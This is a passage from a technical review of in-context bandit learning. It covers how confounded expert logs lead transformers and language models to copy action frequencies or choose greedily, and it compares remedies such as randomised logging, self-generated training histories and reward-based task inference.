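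Scores on these benchmarks are a poor measure of context shift. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues compared five methods, including their own and one other that train the encoder so that its output contains as little information as possible about the logging policy. On Ant-Goal, a task for a simulated four-legged robot, their method scored 79 and the other scored 52, while the remaining three scored 61, 62 and 82. On the cheetah task, their method scored 73 and the other four scored between 66 and 69. The scores may depend as much on how well each method trains its policy as on whether it identifies the task correctly.

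### Frequency copying and greedy choice in language models

Language models can play a bandit described in text. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three of Google's Gemma2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A typical prompt described a room with coloured buttons and listed the earlier actions and their rewards, and the model then chose the next action.

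A model that keeps choosing the same arm may be copying the most frequent action in its history, or it may be choosing greedily, which means picking the arm with the best rewards so far. We can't tell which from the model's own play, because a greedily chosen arm also becomes the most frequent one. Schmied and colleagues therefore wrote the histories themselves. They began each history with random choices among ten arms and then repeated the last action up to 100 times, so the repeated arm was often a poor one.

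The 2-billion-parameter model chose the arm that appeared most often in the history 96% of the time, and it became more certain as repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that arm only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions. It tended to choose greedily instead.

The smaller model's behaviour looks like that of a DPT trained on expert logs, but its cause is uncertain because nobody controlled Gemma2's training data. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the copying is a by-product of supervised pretraining and compare it to the copycat problem in behavioural cloning. Their fine-tuning results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because reinforcement learning would weaken any habit that loses reward, whatever its origin. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning on its own play. When the most frequent action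 had been repeated at most ten times, the share of choices that went to it fell from 70% to 35%, but the share remained high after many repetitions.

A simpler explanation is that the model continues repetitive text. Language models contain circuits called induction heads, which Harutyunyan and colleagues describe as finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what followed it. A hundred lines that all name the green button could trigger such a circuit even if the model has learned nothing about what frequent choices imply. One could test this by stating in the prompt who made the earlier choices. A model that infers a button's quality from the chooser's expertise should copy a player who knew the best button more often than it copies a random number generator, while a model that only repeats text should copy both equally.

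Greedy choice is a separate failure that affected all three model sizes. Schmied and colleagues had the models play 64 bandits for 50 rounds each. With ten arms, the 2-billion model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger models tried 65%. When the models could not write out their reasoning first, they tried only about 25%. Random play would try over 99% in 50 rounds. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%, compared with 92% for random play. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds.

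Another test shows that the model often chose greedily even when it had correctly worked out which arm to try. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the arm with the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% elsewhere in the paper) it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. When the experimenters made the model try every arm at the start, its regret came close to UCB's. The model could therefore use rewards well once it had them, but it explored too little on its own.

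These results may not describe current language models, which are much larger. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but this is doubtful for frequency copying, which fell from 96% in the smallest Gemma2 model to 14% in the largest. Greedy choice is more plausible as a lasting problem because it persisted at every size they tested.

Schmied and colleagues also trained a model to imitate 32,000 runs of UCB, and it achieved regret comparable to UCB's. So supervised training on an expert's choices does not necessarily cause either failure. UCB's logs are unconfounded and include the exploration that the model needs to copy. Testing whether hidden knowledge causes frequency copying in language models would require fine-tuning the same model on logs from an expert who knows the best arm and comparing the two models on histories with repeated bad choices.

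## Remedies and which failure each one addresses

No single remedy fixes all four causes of failure: confounded logs, a model's misreading of its own choices, narrow coverage, and task shift. Each remedy also needs something a developer may not have, such as a simulator, knowledge of the best arm in every training task, or the probability of each logged action.

### Changing the logged data

The most direct remedy is to choose the logged arms without regard to which one is best. Lee and colleagues did this in the 2023 experiment, and the resulting DPT matched Thompson sampling online. But random choices reduce reward, which a hospital or a shop may not accept.

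Randomising only some rounds is less demanding, but it works only if someone records which rounds were random. Yang and Chen's policy with an expert weight $w$ of 0.8 picks at random in a fifth of all rounds. In a log of 150 pulls, the 30 random pulls form an unconfounded log with about ten pulls of each arm. If nobody marked them, the researcher can't separate them from the rest, and the log remains expert-biased.

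Recorded action probabilities offer another way. The researcher gives each training log the weight

$$\prod_i \frac{u(a_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid D_{i-1}; \tau)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability with which the expert chose the arm in that task and $u$ is the probability under random play. In the weighted data, $\pi$ cancels and leaves only $u$, which is the same in every task, so the actions no longer carry information about the best arm.

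Weighting the logs works only for short contexts. At $w = 0.8$, each pull of the best arm multiplies a log's weight by 0.38 and each pull of any other arm multiplies it by 5, so a few logs soon dominate the training set. After three pulls, 100,000 weighted logs are worth about 2,400 equally weighted ones. That number falls to 200 after five pulls and to less than one after ten. At $w = 0.2$, it would still be about 50,000 after ten pulls.

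A researcher who has only previously collected logs can rebuild them. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) fills in incomplete bandit records by sampling with replacement from each arm's recorded rewards. A researcher could use the same method to generate new contexts, repeatedly choosing an arm at random and drawing one of its recorded rewards. The label would be the best arm or, if that is unknown, the arm the expert pulled most often. The expert's knowledge would then reach the model through the label, where it does no harm.

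Rebuilding a log adds no information about the arms' rewards. An arm that was never pulled has no rewards to draw. If an arm was pulled ten times and the noise variance is 0.1, its average reward is typically off by 0.1, and redrawing the same ten rewards doesn't reduce that error. A network might also detect the repeated rewards of a neglected arm and use them to partly infer the original pull counts.

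### Adding logs from an exploring algorithm

A developer can also add whole trajectories from an algorithm that explores well, such as Thompson sampling. If these trajectories make up a share $q$ of otherwise unconfounded logs, the distribution ratio is at most $1/q$, so even a small share greatly improves narrow coverage.

Adding Thompson sampling logs does much less for confounding. Suppose that 10% of the logs come from Thompson sampling and 90% from the expert with $w = 0.8$. A single pull of B isn't enough to identify which kind of log it came from, so the model averages over both. Before accounting for the reward, it gives B a probability of 0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.333, or 81%, compared with 87% if all the logs came from the expert. If the model made the pull itself, the correct probability is 33%. Even with half of the logs from Thompson sampling, the model would still give B 60%.

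### Training on the model's own histories

Wang and colleagues let the partly trained model generate some of its own training data. Their procedure has two phases and runs for 130 iterations.

1. Before training, the researchers draw tasks from a simulator and generate a pool of a million samples with a fixed logging rule. They label the histories with the best action for each task.
2. For the first 50 iterations, the model trains only on this pool, in 1,500 batches of 64 histories per iteration.
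3. In each later iteration, the researchers draw new tasks and let the current model act in them. This produces 640 histories, which they label in the same way.
4. They add 320 histories from the pool, so that one third of the data is original and two thirds is self-generated, and train the model on 50 batches from this mixture.
5. The updated model generates the histories for the next iteration.

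The histories start at 20 rounds and grow in stages to 100. The last 30 iterations use full-length histories, but it is unclear from the description whether a third of these were still original.

The self-generated histories are unconfounded, like any context a model fills with its own choices. If a model pulls arm B first in a thousand new three-armed tasks, B will be the best arm in about a third of them. A model that treats its first pull as strong evidence for B will therefore have a high loss on the other two thirds, and training will reduce the weight it gives to that pull.

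The model must keep generating new histories because its behaviour changes as it learns. Wang and colleagues plotted histories from successive versions of the model and found that they moved closer to those of the ideal predictor during training.

A second model, trained on original histories for all 130 iterations, served as a comparison. From the 50th iteration on, the model with self-generated histories had lower test regret at every iteration. This held in linear bandits, in an inventory problem, and for DPT's own architecture on a bandit with 20 arms. Each measurement was averaged over 128 tasks. The comparison model probably had enough training, because if it kept the schedule of the first phase, it went through 30 times as many batches per iteration after the 50th as the model with self-generated histories.

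Wang and colleagues present the method as a remedy for unfamiliar histories, but their experiments also involve confounding. Their theory assumes that the logging rule depends only on the recorded history, whereas the rule in their experiments starts from the best action and adds random noise. On the 20-armed bandit, it picks an arm one or two places from the best one in each of the first four rounds. The frequency of these deviations then falls gradually to 20% in round 100. If the first four pulls include arms 7 and 11, the best arm must be arm 9, whatever the rewards were. A model can learn to infer the best arm from the logged actions, but this stops working once the model chooses the arms itself.

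When Wang and colleagues compared logging rules, they also compared unconfounded UCB histories with confounded ones. Performance was similar, so the self-generated histories seem to have removed most of the difference between the two. A firmer conclusion would need the same comparison without self-generated histories, which they don't report.

Performance was about the same when original histories made up 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories in the second phase, but worse at 90%. The theoretical bound on the deployment loss is tightest when all the histories are self-generated, but the second phase keeps some original ones because generating histories with a transformer is slow.

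### How much of the counting rule remains

As long as expert logs stay in the mixture, even a perfectly trained model keeps part of the counting rule, because some of its training contexts really did come from an expert. Take the three-armed bandit with $w = 0.8$ again. Let $\kappa$ be the share of expert logs, and let $m$ be the probability that the model itself would have pulled B in all of the first $n$ rounds, given the same rewards. These $n$ pulls then multiply the odds that B is the best arm by

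$$\frac{\kappa\,(13/15)^n + (1-\kappa)\,m}{\kappa\,(1/15)^n + (1-\kappa)\,m}$$

With expert logs only, this is $13^n$. With a third of expert logs, a single pull multiplies the odds by 2.1 instead of 13.

For longer runs, the factor depends on how often the model repeats bad arms. If it does so often, $m$ is large and its training data contain many runs of a bad arm with a different arm as the label, so the factor moves towards 1. If it rarely does, a long run probably came from the expert, and the factor stays high.

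The next table uses the earlier case where the first pull shows that B has a mean of 0.2, so B's true chance of being the best arm is 4%. The model fits the mixture of expert logs and its own histories perfectly.

| Share of expert logs | Probability for B after 1 pull | After 2 pulls | After 3 pulls | Chance of repeating B three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 49% | 0.5% |
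| 33% | 8% | 37% | 58% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 27% | 69% | 79% | 15% |
| 100% | 35% | 88% | 99% | 30% |

When expert logs make up a third of the data, the model still misinterprets three consecutive pulls of the same arm, but it rarely produces such a run itself. At 90%, runs of a bad arm are common again. This agrees with the ablation by Wang and colleagues, although they used a different logging rule.

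Confounded originals also weaken an argument about stability. When a model's predictions change its own training data, training can oscillate without settling. Wang and colleagues argue that a flexible enough network avoids this, because the best prediction for a history is the same no matter what generated it. That is true only of unconfounded histories; in the formula above, the best prediction changes with $m$, and therefore with the model. Wang and colleagues saw no oscillation in their experiments.

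### Who can supply the labels and rewards

To train a model on self-generated histories, a developer needs tasks where the best arm is known and the reward of any arm the model picks is available. A finished log contains only the rewards of arms someone else picked, so a developer with only a log can't use the method directly. Resampling the recorded rewards would give a rough simulator, with the weaknesses described above.

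An expert, if one is available, can supply the labels instead of the simulator. In DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner encounters. The researchers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat. In a bandit the best arm is the same in every round, so one answer per task is enough to label every history from that task. But the learner still has to act in real tasks to obtain the rewards.

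Ortega and colleagues arrive at a similar procedure by treating actions as interventions. In what they call counterfactual teaching, the learner's own action enters the context, but the training target is the action the expert would have taken. For observations such as rewards, they use factual teaching, where the target is what actually happened. Suppose the learner in their example of the prize and the frog opens box 1. The expert would have opened box 1 in only half of such cases, so the learner finds that what it sees in the box predicts the answer and its own choice does not.

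The procedures differ in how much of the old data they keep. If DAgger starts from expert logs and adds an equal amount of new data in each round, the expert logs still make up a tenth of the data after nine rounds. Wang and colleagues keep the share of original histories at a third. Pure counterfactual teaching uses no expert trajectories as contexts, so the learner has no data that would teach it the counting rule.

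### Inferring the task from rewards alone

Another remedy keeps the expert's logs but uses them to learn how rewards depend on the arm and the task, instead of training a model to map context directly to an action. At deployment, the algorithm computes the posterior over tasks from the rewards and leaves out the action probabilities, as Behavior-agnostic Task Inference does in simulated control.

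In the earlier three-armed bandit, the means of B and C are either 0.4 and 0.7 or the reverse, and the noise variance is 0.1. Suppose a deployed model has pulled B four times for rewards of 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and C twice for 0.9 and 0.6. A reward of $r$ from C provides $3(r - 0.55)$ nats of evidence that C is the best arm, and the same reward from B provides $3(0.55 - r)$. The four rewards from B therefore provide 2.1 nats in total, and the two from C provide 1.2.

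The total of 3.3 nats corresponds to odds of 27 to 1, so C has a 96% probability of being the best arm. Including the action factor for $w = 0.8$ would reduce this probability to 14%, because B was pulled two more times than C.

The reward model can be trained on the expert's own logs, since the expert's bias does not distort the rewards. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* uses one sequence model for each action's rewards and treats those rewards as independent across actions. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the idea to decisions that depend on features of the situation. The method trains a sequence model to predict outcomes in past tasks, then makes each decision by generating the outcomes that are still missing. Its regret bounds depend on how good the sequence model is.

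A model trained on raw reward sequences could still learn from pull counts, by inferring an arm's quality from the length of its sequence. In expert logs of 150 pulls at $w = 0.8$, a neglected arm has about ten rewards, so an arm with 40 is almost certainly the best one. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* removes this clue by training on sequences of equal length, which either contain every potential reward of an action or are resampled to fill the missing rounds.

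Inference from rewards can also fail. If the reward model assumes too little noise, the posterior becomes overconfident on noisier tasks. If hidden causes distort the rewards, as in the casino with the blinking machines, the posterior will be wrong no matter how well the model fits the logs.

### Pretraining on reward prediction

In *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues train a transformer called PreDeToR to predict rewards instead of the best arm. The model outputs an estimate for every arm, and the loss in each round is the squared difference between its estimate for the logged arm and the logged reward. Training does not require knowing the best arm or the arms' features. In deployment, the model picks the arm with the highest estimate. A second version samples arms in proportion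 to an exponential of the estimates to explore more.

Mukherjee and colleagues first tested PreDeToR on non-linear bandits with six arms and 50 rounds, using Thompson sampling logs from 100,000 tasks for training and another 200 tasks for testing. PreDeToR had lower regret than both LinUCB, which wrongly assumes linear rewards, and a version of DPT trained with estimates of the best arm as labels. In linear bandits with ten arms and 25 rounds, where LinUCB's assumption is correct, PreDeToR did about as well as LinUCB even though PreDeToR did not see the features. In bandits whose arms share no structure, it only matched the algorithm that had produced its training logs.

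These gains depended on diverse logs. With uniformly random logs, PreDeToR matched LinUCB exactly, and with Thompson sampling logs it nearly matched it. With logs from LinUCB, which drops bad arms quickly, PreDeToR could not predict those arms' rewards correctly and did worse. Algorithm Distillation did better there because it only had to copy LinUCB. Short logs also hurt the DPT baseline, since 25 or 50 rounds are often too few to identify the best arm to use as the label.

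None of these logging policies had access to the best arm's identity, so the experiments don't test confounding. Reward prediction alone would not remove confounding, because the network learns its estimate for arm A only from rounds in which the logging policy chose A. With expert logs at $w = 0.8$ and arm means uniform between 0 and 1, an ideal predictor would predict a reward of 0.70 for every arm before the first pull, although the true average is 0.50.

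Suppose the model then pulls B, whose mean reward turns out to be 0.2. The predictor would estimate A's reward at 0.62, so a greedy player would correctly switch to A. But if the context contained three pulls of B, the predictor would estimate A's reward at only 0.14, and the player would stay with B. The correct estimate is 0.50 in both cases. Reward prediction makes lock-in less likely but doesn't remove its cause, because the action counts are still in the context.

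The same applies to adding reward prediction to a model that predicts actions. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its transformer an optional second output for predicting the observation that follows a chosen action, such as the demand at a given price. This helps with planning, but the action output is still trained on the best action for the same contexts, so the model would still learn to count actions from expert logs.

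### Reweighting suboptimal logs

The Decision Importance Transformer, from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), addresses logs from people who often choose badly by imitating the logged actions but giving good ones more weight. Networks first learn to estimate from the context an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the logging policy's average. A transformer then learns to predict the logged actions, with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantages.

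For example, suppose a task has means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for arms A, B and C, the estimates are exact, and each action is weighted in proportion to $e^{\mu_a/0.1}$. If the log has 50 pulls of each arm, C gets 87% of the total weight. If the log instead comes from a policy that favours B in every task, and has 10, 130 and 10 pulls, C gets only 36% and B gets 63%. A steeper weight, $e^{\mu_a/0.05}$, would raise C's share from 36% to 81%, but would also magnify errors in the estimates, which are largest for arms with few pulls.

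Reweighting helps with poor demonstrators and, to some degree, with narrow logs. It changes which actions the model imitates but leaves the contexts unchanged. If the logging policy had information about the task, its earlier choices still predict which action will receive a high weight, and the model can learn to count those choices.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* tests a related method that learns from preferences instead of rewards. In its duelling-bandit experiments, the trained models clearly outperformed the specialised algorithm DTS and improved on the policies that had supplied their contexts. Because the training logs were uniformly random, these results show that a model can do better than its data, but they don't show that it can overcome expert bias.

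### When the expert's choices should count

Removing the link between counts and quality makes a model worse if the contexts at deployment also come from experts. In the bandit with two possible tasks, suppose an expert with $w = 0.8$ has made three pulls, all on B or C. Choosing the arm with more pulls finds the best arm 98.5% of the time, while choosing by rewards alone finds it only 79% of the time. A model that recommends an arm from finished expert records should therefore keep the counting rule, as DPT-Exp did in the 2023 experiment.

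The conflict disappears if someone records who chose each action. Let $E$ be the set of rounds in which the expert chose. The correct posterior includes the action factor for those rounds only:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; T(\tau) \prod_i R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i) \prod_{i \in E} \pi(a_i \mid D_{i-1}; \tau)$$

A model can then start from an expert's log, learn from the expert's choices, and continue without treating its own choices as the expert's.

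A DPT could learn the same distinction if every action in its context were marked with its source and the training data included self-generated or random histories as well as expert ones. A model trained only on expert histories would never see the other mark, so it would not learn to treat it differently. Marking the source would also improve mixed training, because the model would no longer have to infer from a run of pulls whether an expert had produced it.

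### The remedies side by side

The table includes two remedies from the experiments on unfamiliar tasks: a wider range of training tasks and the curiosity bonus of Yang and Chen.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the logged actions | Confounded logs and the resulting misreading of the model's own choices; narrow coverage if the pulls are spread out | Task shift | Control over logging, or a record of which pulls were random |
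| Weight logs by action probabilities | Confounded logs, for short contexts | Narrow coverage, task shift | Recorded action probabilities |
| Rebuild logs from recorded rewards | Confounded logs | Arms with few or no pulls, task shift | Several rewards per arm in each task |
| Add logs from an exploring algorithm | Narrow coverage | Much of the confounding, task shift | Access to the training tasks |
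| Train on self-generated histories | The model's misreading of its own choices; poor coverage of the contexts it creates | Some counting while confounded logs remain, task shift | A simulator or live tasks, and the best arm in each |
| DAgger or counterfactual teaching | The same | Some counting in DAgger while old expert logs remain, task shift | Live tasks and an expert who can be asked |
| Infer the task from rewards alone | Confounded logs and the misreading of the model's own choices | Distorted rewards, arms without data, task shift | A reward model and a prior over tasks |
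| Predict rewards instead of the best arm | Missing labels | Confounded logs, narrow coverage, task shift | Diverse logs |
| Reweight logged actions | Poor demonstrators | Confounded logs, much of the narrow coverage, task shift | Good estimates of each action's advantage |
| Widen the range of training tasks | Task shift | Confounded logs | A simulator or varied real tasks |
| Add a curiosity bonus | Too little exploration | Confounded logs, large task shifts | True arm means, or good estimates |
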